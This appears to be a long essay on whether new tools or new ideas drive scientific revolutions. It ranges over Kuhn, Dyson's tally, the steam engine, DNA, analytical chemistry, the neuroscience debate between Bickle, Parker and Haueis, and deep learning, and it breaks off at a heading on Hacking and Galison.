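# Do new tools or new ideas drive scientific revolutions? The historical debate and the case of machine learning

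## The question and its terms

A scientific revolution is a large and fairly rapid change in what a field believes or how it works. Historians, philosophers and scientists have argued for decades over what causes these changes. Some credit new ideas, which lead researchers to reinterpret familiar facts, and others credit new tools, which let researchers see or calculate things that nobody could before. Almost everyone agrees that science needs both, but they disagree about which one drives revolutions, in large part because they mean different things by "drives".

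A recent case easily fits both the view that new tools drive scientific revolutions and the view that new ideas do. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in which computer programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, by a margin that startled the field. Its entry was a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to such networks, an approach known as deep learning.

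The Toronto team's win can be credited to new tools or to an idea. Researchers had worked out the main parts of the design in the 1980s, but they lacked the fast graphics chips and the more than one million labelled photographs that the Toronto team had, which supports the case for tools. But anyone could buy the chips, and every contestant had the photographs. The big win went to people who had held on to an unfashionable view of how machines should learn, which supports the case for an idea.

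### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's *parameters*. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million of them, and today's large language models have many billions.

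*Training* means finding good values for the parameters. It starts from random values and a *dataset*, a collection of examples. The network produces an answer for each example, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the *loss*. For a photograph, the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct label; for text, when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The training program then moves every parameter *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

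w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would change if *w* increased slightly. Finding that rate for each parameter separately would take millions of runs of the network for a single step. The *backpropagation* algorithm finds all of them in one sweep from the last layer back to the first, using roughly as much computation as two more runs.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen at the same time. The *graphics processor*, a chip originally designed to draw video games, is well suited to this work because it performs thousands of simple operations in parallel. *Compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a network or run an experiment. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples.

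### Kuhn's account of revolutions

Four writers frame the debate. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, described revolutions as replacing one way of seeing a field with another. Freeman Dyson, also a physicist, answered that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do, according to Ashutosh Jogalekar's summary in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*. The philosopher Ian Hacking defended the independence of experiment from theory and wrote about very large revolutions that span many sciences. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, studied the machines of particle physics and how groups with different training work together around them.

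Kuhn comes first because the others partly define themselves against him. Hardly any specialist now accepts his model in detail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), yet it remains by far the most discussed.

The model starts from the *paradigm*. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used the word for an achievement that a whole community recognises and that gives it model problems and solutions for a time. More loosely, the word also covers the accompanying theories and standards. Kuhn called work within a paradigm *normal science* and likened it to solving puzzles. A scientist assumes that the puzzle has an answer, and colleagues who see a failure blame the scientist rather than the theory.

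Eighteenth-century chemistry illustrates the later steps. Chemists then held that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. Among its successes, the theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since every metal contained phlogiston and the ores did not. It also had an *anomaly*, a result that does not fit the theory. Some metals gain weight when roasted, although they should have been losing phlogiston. Chemists had known this for centuries without being much troubled, partly because few of them used weight to measure how much matter a body contained.

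The anomaly got worse as chemists made the balance standard equipment and learned to capture the gases that reactions give off, because they found more and more cases of weight gain. As they absorbed Newton's theory of gravity, they also became persuaded that more weight must mean more matter. Defenders of phlogiston patched the theory, some by giving phlogiston a negative weight. According to Kuhn, by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists working on gases, a state he called a *crisis*. Antoine Lavoisier ended it with a rival theory, in which a burning body takes up oxygen from the air. Kuhn thought the rival was essential because scientists give up a paradigm only in exchange for another, not because of bad results alone.

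A revolution in Kuhn's strict sense is the last step, a non-cumulative episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of an old one instead of simply adding to it. His most careful example is mass. At speeds far below that of light, Einstein's equations of motion look exactly like Newton's. But the symbol for mass still stands for Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, while Newton's cannot. Kuhn called paradigms that differ in this way *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a common measure. Because they also differ over which problems matter and what counts as a solution, no experiment settles the choice by itself. Joseph Priestley, for example, isolated the new gas before Lavoisier explained it, but died without accepting that it was oxygen.

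In this scheme, instruments belong mostly to normal science. Scientists build a synchrotron or a radio telescope once they trust a paradigm enough to know which facts are worth the money. The Atwood machine, a device with weights and a pulley, gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law almost a century after Newton published it. Its readings would have meant nothing to someone who did not know the law. People using ordinary pan balances had found no regularity in electrical attraction before Charles Coulomb found the law with special apparatus. Kuhn argued that Coulomb could design this apparatus only because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

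Yet instruments play a large part in Kuhn's own histories. The balance helped turn the weight that metals gain when roasted from a curiosity into a crisis. He conceded that unexpected results could not occur without special apparatus, which scientists build mainly to get results they expect. But he denied that apparatus is enough, because only someone who knows precisely what should have happened can see an anomaly.

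His history of the ether is a good example. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium, the ether, and they built equipment to detect the earth's drift through it. When they found no drift, they supposed that moving bodies drag some ether along with them, and kept their theory. Toward the end of the century they came to accept James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which proved very hard to reconcile with ether drag. The old null results became a serious problem only then, although the instrument readings had not changed.

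Kuhn admitted in his preface that, apart from a few asides, he had said nothing about the role of technological advance, and he doubted that including it would alter his main theses. That is a large omission from a theory of revolutions, and his definition makes it seem more acceptable than it should. If a revolution is a replacement of concepts, a new instrument cannot amount to one, however much it changes a field.

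The definition is narrow in other ways. X-rays overturned expectations for physicists who worked with cathode rays, but astronomers could accept them as one more fact. Late in life, Kuhn came to think that most revolutions resemble the branching of a species, with a new specialty splitting off and leaving the parent field largely intact. The historian I. B. Cohen set different tests, including that the scientists involved see themselves as revolutionaries and that their contemporaries agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Copernicus fails these tests. The looser sense of revolution, a large and fairly rapid change in beliefs or in ways of working, at least leaves open whether tools or ideas cause the change.

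### Tools and ideas

In this report, a *tool* is anything that researchers use to produce, measure or process results, such as an instrument, a chip, a dataset or a piece of software. An *idea* is a new concept, theory or design principle that someone could have written down before any new tool existed. Most things are clearly one or the other, but some are hard to classify.

Some inventions, such as the telescope and calculus, are both tools and ideas. A telescope is a tool because somebody has to grind the lenses before anyone can use it to see the moons of Jupiter. But its design, two lenses arranged in a tube, is an idea that fits on a scrap of paper. Calculus is an idea that Newton and Leibniz needed only paper to create, and physicists have used it as a tool for processing results ever since.

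Backpropagation also began as an idea and became a tool, but over a shorter period. It is an application of the chain rule of calculus, and researchers published it long before computers could do much with it. Today a programmer can use it with one line of code and may never have derived it. The software library behind that line is entirely text, so a strict reading of the definition would count it as an idea, since someone could have written it down decades earlier. But the library belongs with the tools, because it makes concepts easier to try out without adding a new one.

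A *benchmark*, a fixed task and score that a field uses to compare methods, is harder to classify as a tool or an idea. ImageNet is a set of hand-labelled photographs with a rule for counting mistakes, so it is a tool in the way a ruler is. It also reflects a decision that sorting photographs is a good test of progress in computer vision, and decisions about which problems count are a large part of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm.

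In some cases the line between tools and ideas cannot be drawn, and Kuhn gives the best example. Priestley and Lavoisier both used a standard test for the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of the sample with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and in all experience up to then, any other gas had left more. Their new gas left close to one volume, so both men took it for a form of common air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained.

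The glassware had worked perfectly, but it could not be used to test anything without the recipe, which contained a belief about which gases exist. It is useful to ask which part of such a procedure was new in a particular episode, but not whether the procedure as a whole is a tool or an idea.

### Four senses of "driven"

"Driven" causes more trouble than either noun, because people use it for at least four different claims.

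It can be a claim about *order*, that is, whether the tool or the idea came first. In the 2012 case, the network design preceded the chips by decades. Dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but coming first does not establish causation, and the order often depends on the starting date one chooses.

Saying that a tool or an idea drove a revolution can mean that it was *necessary*, so the change could not have happened without it. The Toronto team probably would not have won if it had lacked either backpropagation or the million photographs. Often both the tool and the idea were necessary, but the answer always depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

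Something is *scarce* if its absence was holding a field back at a given date, when everything else the field needed was already available. For image recognition around 2010, chips and data seem to have been scarce, since the design of the neural networks had already been published. But if many laboratories had the hardware and still didn't work on neural networks, then willingness to take a risk on them was scarce as well.

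The last term is *content*, meaning what changed. A telescope can change what astronomers believe about the heavens. The tool may then have come first and been the scarce item, but the content of the revolution is an idea. Kuhn accepted that tools are often necessary but held that the content of a revolution is conceptual. Someone can agree with him on both points and still think that tools were what the field lacked at the time.

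### The steam engine and the science of heat

According to an old saying, science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. People usually credit it to the physiologist Lawrence Henderson, but Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* found no original source, only later writers repeating it. The steam engine and thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, are a good test case for the four senses because the senses give different answers about it.

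The saying looks right about the order of events. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine at work near Birmingham in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. Sadi Carnot, a young French engineer, published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and the science took its lasting form around 1850.

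Earlier in the steam engine's history, however, ideas came first. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so that the weight of the atmosphere, rather than the pressure of the steam, drove the piston down. In *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, Ferguson traced this design back to Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal, who established that atmospheric pressure exists, and to the later experimenters who made it do work. He called that sequence of ideas "an indispensable prerequisite" of the engine.

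The historian Anton Howes disputes this claim of necessity in *Why Wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?* In 1615, almost three decades before Torricelli's work, the engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain powered by sunlight. Copper vessels heated up by day and forced water out through a pipe; at night they cooled and drew more water up from a cistern below. Atmospheric pressure pushed the water up, but de Caus did not know that air has weight. He thought that nature abhors a vacuum, and this mistaken theory was enough for him to design the fountain. Savery's pump used much the same principle, and Howes finds it plausible that someone could have developed it into an engine like Newcomen's without the science.

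Howes has shown that a device can use atmospheric pressure before anyone understands it, but it is much less certain that a practical engine could have been built without that understanding. De Caus's fountain completed one cycle a day, while Newcomen's engine made about fourteen strokes a minute. Ferguson traces the engine's cylinder and piston to the vacuum experiments of Otto von Guericke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin. Chance may also have helped. One contemporary reported that Newcomen discovered the value of spraying water inside the cylinder when a leak let water in and the sudden vacuum wrecked the machine.

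We can also ask the reverse question, whether thermodynamics could have arisen without the steam engine. Carnot took his question from the engine. He wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work obtainable from a given quantity of heat, and whether another vapour would do better than steam. He did not get the answer from the engine. The key concept in his *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* is a process that can run equally well backwards. In *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, Norton (2022) argues that this concept came from a theory of ordinary machines that Carnot's father, Lazare, had published in 1783. Lazare had shown that machines waste motion whenever their parts collide with a shock, and that movements which avoid shocks are reversible. In his son's theory, jumps in temperature take the place of shocks. Norton thinks history cannot tell us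 whether Carnot would have looked for a general theory at all without his father's example.

From this, Carnot argued that no heat engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. A reversible engine takes heat from a hot body, produces work, and delivers heat to a cold body, with only a tiny temperature difference wherever heat passes. Run in reverse, it uses the same amount of work to carry the same heat back. If a better engine existed, part of its output could drive the reversible engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body. Some work would be left over, and the process could be repeated indefinitely. This would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible. The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol or mercury. To defend treating a vanishingly small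 temperature difference as none, Carnot appealed to the differential calculus, an idea that was by then used as a tool.

If we ask whether tools or ideas were scarcer, the answer depends on the date. Savery had a workable principle for a steam pump in 1698 but lacked the tools to build it well. The metalworkers of his day could not make vessels to hold steam at several atmospheres, so the pump failed in the deep mines he meant it for. By 1824 engines were everywhere, but the field lacked a guiding idea. Carnot complained that their theory was "very little understood" and that people still tried to improve them almost by chance. Norton finds nothing close to a general theory in other writing on steam engines from the same years, although the writers had the same machines to look at.

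The content of the change was theoretical, and it qualifies as a revolution in Kuhn's strict sense. Carnot reasoned as if heat were a fluid, caloric, that passes through an engine without loss, much as water passes over a mill wheel. His successors kept his limit on engine efficiency but abandoned the fluid, because a working engine turns some of the heat into work. Kuhn pointed out that the conservation of energy, which now looks like a mere addition to older physics, could enter science only after physicists had rejected caloric. From the 1850s, engine designers, especially of marine engines, began to use the theory to decide what to build.

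## Dyson's list of revolutions, and tests of it in chemistry and neuroscience

The steam engine alone can't show what usually drives revolutions. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Freeman Dyson counted seven major revolutions driven by concepts in the past five hundred years, and about twenty driven by tools. The concept-driven ones were those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, and the creation of quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

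Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reprints a version of the argument from a talk Dyson gave in honour of the mathematician George Green. Dyson said that a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that people then have to explain. His prime examples of tool-driven revolutions were Galileo's use of the telescope in astronomy and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules, which he credited to Francis Crick and James Watson. He thought that the public notices concept-driven revolutions more, and that Kuhn's brilliant book had misled a generation into believing there was no other kind.

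Dyson used the word "tool" broadly enough to include software. Haueis (2022), in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*, takes an example from Dyson's next book, *The Sun, the Genome and the Internet* (1999). The astronomer Alexander Wolszczan found planets around a pulsar, the spinning remnant of a dead star, by pairing an old radio telescope with a new tool, a computer program that could analyse weak and irregular pulses. The Marginalian (2012) quotes Dyson's view, from the same book, that science combined concepts from philosophy with tools from skilled crafts.

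The historian Derek de Solla Price had made a similar case for scientific instruments before Dyson, in the early 1980s, though without a tally of revolutions. Price thought that the craft of making instruments developed largely independently of theory, and that a new technique often opened up a field before anyone had a theory that required it.

He also qualified it sooner than his reputation suggests. MacTutor's *Freeman Dyson* quotes him writing in 1996 that great advances usually come from new tools rather than new doctrines. By 1999 he was comparing Kuhn with Galison, and the blog post *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces a passage in which he called both pictures true but incomplete and said they differed mostly in emphasis. In his view, Kuhn looked at science as a theorist who took the data for granted, while Galison looked at it as an experimenter who admired the ingenuity and organisation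 that produce the data. Dyson was a theorist but found Galison's view more congenial.

He returned to the subject in *Science* in 2012. Ashutosh Jogalekar, writing in Scientific American, interpreted him as believing by then that conceptual and tool-driven advances alternate and build on each other. That claim is much weaker and more plausible than a count of twenty to seven.

### Recoding the list

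An obvious defect of the score is that Dyson never published the list of twenty. In the George Green talk he said he would not attempt a complete list, so readers can check only the two entries he named. In *The Evolution of Science*, an essay on a related theme, he wrote that he was not a historian and that he told stories instead of digging deep into the sources.

Dyson's account of Kuhn is also questionable. Dyson said that Kuhn based his whole idea of a revolution on one example, quantum mechanics. But Kuhn had written a book about an earlier revolution, *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), and *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* relies heavily on Copernicus, Lavoisier and Einstein. Lavoisier's chemistry is not among Dyson's seven.

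The double helix is the better of the two named entries to examine because so much is known about who had what information. In X-ray diffraction, a researcher fires X-rays through a crystal or fibre. The atoms scatter the rays, which interfere with one another and leave a pattern of spots on film. The spacing of the spots reveals distances that repeat inside the molecule. The film records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where its crests fell. Without the phases, researchers could not calculate the positions of DNA's atoms directly. They had to propose a structure, work out what pattern it would produce, and compare that with the pattern on film.

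Physicists discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912, and others had used it to take pictures of DNA by the late 1930s, so the tool came long before the double helix model. It was also nearly necessary. Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling took much sharper pictures in London in 1952, and these, with Franklin's measurements, gave Watson and Crick the dimensions that their model had to match. Linus Pauling, the leading chemist of the day, worked without such good pictures and published an incorrect model with three strands.

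On the other hand, Watson and Crick took none of the X-ray pictures. They worked in Cambridge with metal plates and cardboard cut-outs of the four chemical bases, the units whose order carries genetic information. Franklin had better data but had not yet reached the structure. Watson and Crick had an idea she lacked, that each base pairs with one particular partner on the opposite strand. This idea also explained the ratios of the bases that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found, and it immediately suggested how a gene could be copied.

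This case is unclear by Dyson's own test. The shape of DNA was a new discovery, which counts for the tool. But biologists had known for half a century that organisms pass on discrete hereditary factors, and base pairing explained that old fact in a new way, which counts for the idea. *Experience generalized* places the episode in a longer series: people first saw genetic material through microscopes, later recognised a helix in X-ray images, and finally used algorithms to piece together the human genome. A historian might count that series as three revolutions driven by tools, or as a single long one.

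The telescope is a more secure entry, since the moons of Jupiter were certainly a new discovery, but it overlaps with the Copernican and Newtonian entries. Copernicus published his system in 1543, Galileo turned his telescope on the sky in 1609, and Newton explained the motions of the planets in 1687. Dyson counted two conceptual revolutions and one driven by tools. Many historians would describe a single revolution in ideas that took a century and a half, and that the telescope did a great deal to persuade people to accept.

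The list of concepts is just as flexible. The chemist Jogalekar named four revolutions in chemistry that Kuhn might have recognised: the sorting out of elements and compounds by Lavoisier and others, Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, and the use of quantum mechanics to explain the chemical bond. The urea result mattered because it put a substance from living things in the same category as substances from non-living ones. Dyson's quantum entry can cover the last of the four, but his list omits the other three, as well as thermodynamics.

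The tools can multiply even faster. Bickle (2016), in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, counts four tool-driven revolutions in a single science in sixty years.

| How the revolutions are coded | Concepts | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Dyson's own count | 7 | about 20 |
| Add Lavoisier, Wöhler, Mendeleev and thermodynamics | 11 | about 20 |
| Make the same additions and move the double helix to concepts | 12 | about 19 |
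| Dyson's count, with Copernicus, Galileo and Newton as one conceptual revolution | 6 | about 19 |
| Dyson's count, plus Bickle's four | 7 | about 24 |

Tools stay ahead in every row, but the ratio ranges from about 3:2 to more than 3:1, and none of the changes is unreasonable. A stricter coder could go further and apply Kuhn's strict sense of a revolution, which would leave the tool column empty by definition. Some entries in the other column would also be in doubt. Most biologists did not accept all of Darwin's theory until they had combined it with genetics in the 1930s, which is slow for a revolution, and many psychologists would remove Freud.

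The deeper problem is that these counts use a larger unit for concepts than for tools. Dyson's concepts are as large as Newton's mechanics, which a science gets once in several generations, while Bickle's tools arrive in one field every fifteen years. If historians counted concepts as finely as Bickle counts tools, base pairing, the chemical bond and the gene would each be on the list. Dyson's tally shows that a history of science without tools would leave out a lot of what happened, but it cannot show that tools matter three times as much as concepts.

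### A revolution without a crisis

The philosopher Davis Baird described a change in chemistry that Kuhn's definition excludes. Analytical chemists find out what a sample contains and in what amounts. Around 1920 they did this mainly through reactions. A chemist dissolved the sample, added known substances one after another, watched for a colour or a solid, then filtered, dried and weighed the product. By about 1950 they relied on instruments that identify substances by physical properties, such as the wavelengths of light they absorb or give off.

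Baird argued that the practice of the field had changed radically without any of the steps in Kuhn's sequence. Chemists had not accumulated anomalies or faced a crisis. The old and new methods were not incommensurable either, because chemists used both to measure the same things, such as the amount of nickel in a steel, and a laboratory could analyse one sample both ways and compare the results.

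The change in analytical chemistry, then, was in the tools themselves and the skills that went with them, whereas Galileo's telescope led people to change their beliefs about something else. Analytical chemistry does not quite fit Dyson's test, since the main effect of the new instruments was to answer familiar questions in a different way. Anyone who reserves the word "revolution" for changes of belief has to say that analytical chemistry did not have one, which someone who worked in the field through those thirty years might find hard to accept.

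The tools in this case still depended on ideas. A spectrometer can identify a metal only because physicists had learned that each element has its own pattern of wavelengths. Haueis points out that Baird himself, writing with Thomas Faust about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, recognised that building an instrument can depend heavily on theory.

### Do complex subjects favour tools?

Jogalekar was "in almost complete agreement" with Dyson about chemistry, and he proposed a reason that Dyson had not given. Physics can be very hard, but chemists and biologists study systems with many layers and interacting parts, whose behaviour nobody can derive from first principles. Theorists have to use approximations. Where theory is weak, he argued, people learn mostly by measuring, so a new way to measure makes the largest difference.

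His evidence comes from molecular structure. Quantum chemistry starts from the simplest molecule, one electron and two hydrogen nuclei, and uses a series of approximations to treat larger ones. It can often predict how molecules with hundreds of atoms behave. But most of what chemists know about structure and bonding came from a handful of experimental techniques, above all X-ray diffraction and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses magnetic fields and radio waves to locate atoms. Chemists have used these techniques to work out millions of structures, from table salt to the ribosome, which makes proteins in cells. Jogalekar judged it far harder to predict how a simple molecule will crystallise than to crystallise it by trial and error. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves magnetism and machine grease* uses the same two techniques to argue that mundane improvements in machinery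 can start a revolution.

Dyson expected theory to catch up in some areas, and wrote that one revolution still to come was a theory of how a protein folds into its shape. Instead, the company DeepMind built AlphaFold, a neural network that learned from the many structures experimenters had already determined and now predicts most protein shapes well. AlphaFold is a tool that came without a general theory of folding, so it supports Dyson's argument about complexity better than his forecast did.

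But complexity cannot be the whole explanation. Jogalekar described physics as the home of conceptual revolutions, but Dyson, himself a physicist, said that most revolutions in physics had been driven by tools too. And biology, despite its complexity, has a very general theory in natural selection, which is also its most far-reaching. Jogalekar acknowledged this exception but noted that biology had produced nothing comparable in the century and a half since. His suggestion works best as a claim about frequency. Good general ideas are rarer in complicated subjects, so tools account for a larger share of the revolutions there.

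### Neuroscience as a test

If he is right, revolutions in neuroscience should come mostly from new tools. The philosopher John Bickle thinks they do. He credits four revolutions to new tools: electrodes fine enough to record from a single nerve cell, methods for engineering mammals that lack a chosen gene, scanners that image the working human brain, and *optogenetics*, which uses light to switch selected nerve cells on or off. He claims that revolutions in the field over those sixty years depended "exclusively" on new experimental tools, and that Kuhn's account of them is wrong.

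The second case shows what he means. By the late 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that memory depends on *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells after intense activity. Richard Morris had tested this by giving rats a drug that prevents the strengthening. He put them in a pool of cloudy water, which they could escape by reaching a platform. Rats on the drug could learn to swim to the platform when it had a visible marker, but they did badly when it was hidden and they had to remember where it lay relative to objects around the room. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for such memories, show the same pattern.

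The result was suggestive but had an obvious flaw. The drug blocked a receptor, which might disturb the hippocampus in other ways. Researchers needed to stop potentiation without affecting ordinary signalling between cells, and no drug of this type could do that.

Mario Capecchi had meanwhile found a way to disable a chosen gene in mice. In 1992 Alcino Silva and his colleagues used it to remove the gene for an enzyme abundant at the connections between nerve cells. In slices of the animals' brains, ordinary signals between cells looked normal, but most cells did not show potentiation. In the pool, the mice eventually learned to reach the marked platform as well as their normal littermates did, but they never found the hidden one as quickly. Five months later a second group disabled four other genes, each in a separate strain of mice. Only one strain had trouble with both potentiation and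 the hidden platform. That strain also had misplaced cells in the hippocampus, so the evidence from it was harder to interpret.

Bickle draws two concepts from this history. The *motivating problem* is what existing tools cannot do. He insists that it is not a Kuhnian anomaly, since nobody was puzzled about why the drug fell short, and even the most conservative experimenters agreed that the field needed something better. *Hook experiments* are the first striking uses of the new tool, which persuade others to adopt it. Morris himself co-wrote a review that predicted "a small industrial revolution". Further experiments then made the tool more precise, so that researchers could silence a gene in one region of the brain or for a limited time. They also spread the tool well beyond the specialists. Today any serious biomedical institution has a facility for making such animals.

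Optogenetics followed a similar course. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually taken from algae, into chosen nerve cells, and an optical fibre delivers the light. In 2007 researchers in Karl Deisseroth's laboratory used it on a small group of cells deep in the brains of sleeping mice. Pulses at more than five per second made the animals wake sooner, while one pulse per second had no effect. In 2013 Susumu Tonegawa's group gave mice a false memory. They labelled the cells that were active while a mouse explored one box, and later switched those cells on with light while the mouse received shocks in a different box. Back in the first box, where it had never been shocked, the mouse froze in fear. The number of optogenetics papers rose from roughly 100 in 2010 to almost 900 in the first half of 2015.

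### Parker's reply

The neuroscientist David Parker answered Bickle in 2018. He thought it reasonable to call optogenetics a revolutionary technique, but objected that experimenters had used it to answer questions they already had, in terms they already used. For instance, one celebrated experiment used light to turn on cells that control thirst. Scientists had connected the part of the brain containing those cells with drinking since at least 1970. The new work identified two groups of cells with opposite effects, which is an advance but not a new conception of thirst.

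Parker could also cite experts in the technique. Edward Boyden, who helped to develop optogenetics, had written in 2015 that it had made neural circuits easier to study but had not produced a major paradigm shift. Other leading users gave similar answers when a journal asked them whether the method had brought a breakthrough in fundamental understanding. One said "not yet", and another said that the findings so far were confirmatory.

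Gene targeting fits this description too, even in Bickle's account. Morris wrote in a review that the new mice had vindicated and extended his own earlier results. Parker suggested that a specialist in potentiation who had left the field before 1990 could easily follow it today.

Bickle and Parker disagree about few of the facts. Both accept that experimental practice changed enormously and that the central hypothesis about memory was older than the tools. They disagree about what counts as a revolution. For Bickle it is a change in what neuroscientists can do, which he measures by how widely they adopt a technique. For Parker, as for Kuhn, it is a change in concepts, so a technique counts only if it leads to one. On that definition, new evidence about how many laboratories use light to control nerve cells cannot count against him. Bickle's definition has the opposite weakness, because a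 tool that spread through every laboratory could qualify as a revolution even if neuroscientists learned little from it.

Parker's historical cases raise a more substantial disagreement, about whether scientists lacked tools or ideas. In the nineteenth century, physiologists assumed that nerve signals were too fast to measure. Hermann von Helmholtz measured their speed with new equipment, but he thought the assumption had held the field back more than any lack of technique. A few decades later, Camillo Golgi invented a stain that makes individual nerve cells visible. He saw one continuous network under the microscope. Santiago Ramón y Cajal improved the stain and saw separate cells. Both men needed the stain, so it cannot by itself explain why Cajal's view won. Parker partly credits Cajal's decision to study young and simple nervous systems, where the cells are easier to follow.

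His most recent case is the growth of new nerve cells in adult brains. Joseph Altman reported it in rats and cats in the 1960s, using a radioactive marker that dividing cells absorb, and Michael Kaplan supported his finding in the 1970s with electron microscopy. Textbooks went on denying it until at least 1991. Opinion changed in the 1990s, after several groups found the same thing with a more convenient marker. Because the older tools had already produced similar results, Parker concludes that neuroscientists had been unwilling to look at awkward evidence.

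That reading is fair, but a better tool may also be what it takes to wear down a prejudice. The newer marker was faster and simpler, and researchers could combine it with stains that distinguish nerve cells from their supporting cells, a distinction that had been the main point in dispute. In picking examples, Bickle started from famous techniques and Parker from famous doctrines, so each was likely to find the kind of revolution he was looking for. Bickle partly concedes this in a note, granting that his focus on periods when concepts were stable may hide conceptual revolutions.

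### Tools and concepts that form together

Philipp Haueis rejects Dyson and Bickle's shared assumption that tool-driven change is mostly separate from conceptual change. He finds that scientists often form new concepts while they are building the tool.

His best example is a 1959 study of frogs. Researchers had been testing the frog's eye with small spots of light, assuming that each nerve fibre signals the brightness at some point in the scene. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues suspected that this assumption was keeping researchers from seeing what the eye does. They put a frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere and used a magnet to slide dark discs and other objects around on it, while an electrode recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They varied size, shape, speed, path and lighting to find which of these a fibre needed in order to respond.

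They found four types of fibre, one of which responded only to objects with a convex edge. These fibres fired strongly when the team moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of the frog's habitat, but did not fire when the team moved the photograph itself. They called the fibres "bug perceivers", and the idea of a "bug detector" developed into the general concept of a feature detector, a nerve cell tuned to a significant event in the outside world.

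The experiment needed new tools. The group developed platinum-coated electrodes and added gelatin to the plating bath, because the electrodes otherwise burned a crust onto themselves inside living tissue. Using an electron microscope, a colleague found about thirty times as many fibres in the nerve as anyone had thought. The team defined "bug detector" through the set-up itself, as the thing that responds to this kind of object under these conditions. They had neither brought the concept with them as a theory nor thought of it after the instruments were finished. Haueis concludes that building the tool and forming the concept were parts of one process.

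A tool can also help create a concept but be too imprecise to investigate it fully. In 2001 Marcus Raichle's group wanted a baseline for brain scans, because certain areas unexpectedly became less active when people started a task. The group used a scanner that tracks radioactive tracers to measure what share of the available oxygen each area extracts from the blood. The share was nearly the same everywhere in people at rest, and the group defined the brain's "default mode" by this balance. The scanner was too coarse to show what maintains the balance. Other researchers soon applied the name to something different, a network of areas whose activity rises and falls together. The network idea spread widely, although researchers still don't agree on what the network does. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) also uses the default mode network as one of its test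 cases, and argues that a concept succeeds or fails relative to the goals of the field that uses it.

Haueis also disputes Bickle's favourite example, in which Silva's group confirmed the link between potentiation and memory by disabling genes. The technique made the confirmation possible, but the group could not have stated the hypothesis without the concept of potentiation. They also needed a reason to choose that enzyme out of thousands. They had one because, in a 1985 model, enzymes of this kind acted as molecular switches that could store information for a long time.

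Bickle has since strengthened his claim. In *Putting Theory in its Place*, he argues that theory in neurobiology depends on tools, and that the tools come from tinkering that no theory guides. Garrido Wainer (2022), in *Understanding the development and use of tools in neuroscience*, describes this as giving theory a tertiary role. One of Bickle's examples is David Hubel, who needed an electrode that could record from a single cell in the visual cortex for hours. Glass electrodes bent or broke, so Hubel turned to metal as the obvious choice and learned to sharpen it by trial and error.

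Haueis can accept much of this, because he separates concepts from theories. A *theory* is a model of the system under study, while a *concept* can be just a name for whatever responds to convex shapes. Hubel may have had no theory of electrodes, but he knew that he wanted to record from single cells and map what each one responds to. The remaining disagreement is over whether tools come first, and here Haueis cites the *ion channel*, a pore in a nerve cell's membrane that lets charged atoms through.

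Bickle says that the concept depended on the *patch clamp*, a fine glass pipette that Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann developed in the 1970s to seal onto a tiny area of membrane and measure the current through one channel. But Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had already proposed the concept in 1952. Bickle replies that they relied on an earlier tool, Kenneth Cole's voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across a membrane steady. Cole in turn relied on Lord Kelvin's equation for electrical cables, which let him think of a nerve signal in terms of voltage. Each side can always cite an earlier tool or concept, so Haueis infers that neither tools nor concepts have priority.

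This is a strong argument if "driven" refers to whether tools or ideas came first. But it doesn't show that tools and concepts were equally scarce at every step. After 1952, neurobiologists had the concept of a channel but couldn't measure the current through a single one for more than twenty years. Theory did little to shorten the wait. According to Bickle, Neher and Sakmann spent four years using theoretical ideas to try to improve the seal between pipette and membrane, without success, and then found a reliable way to make it by luck.

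## Laboratory histories: Hacking and Galison

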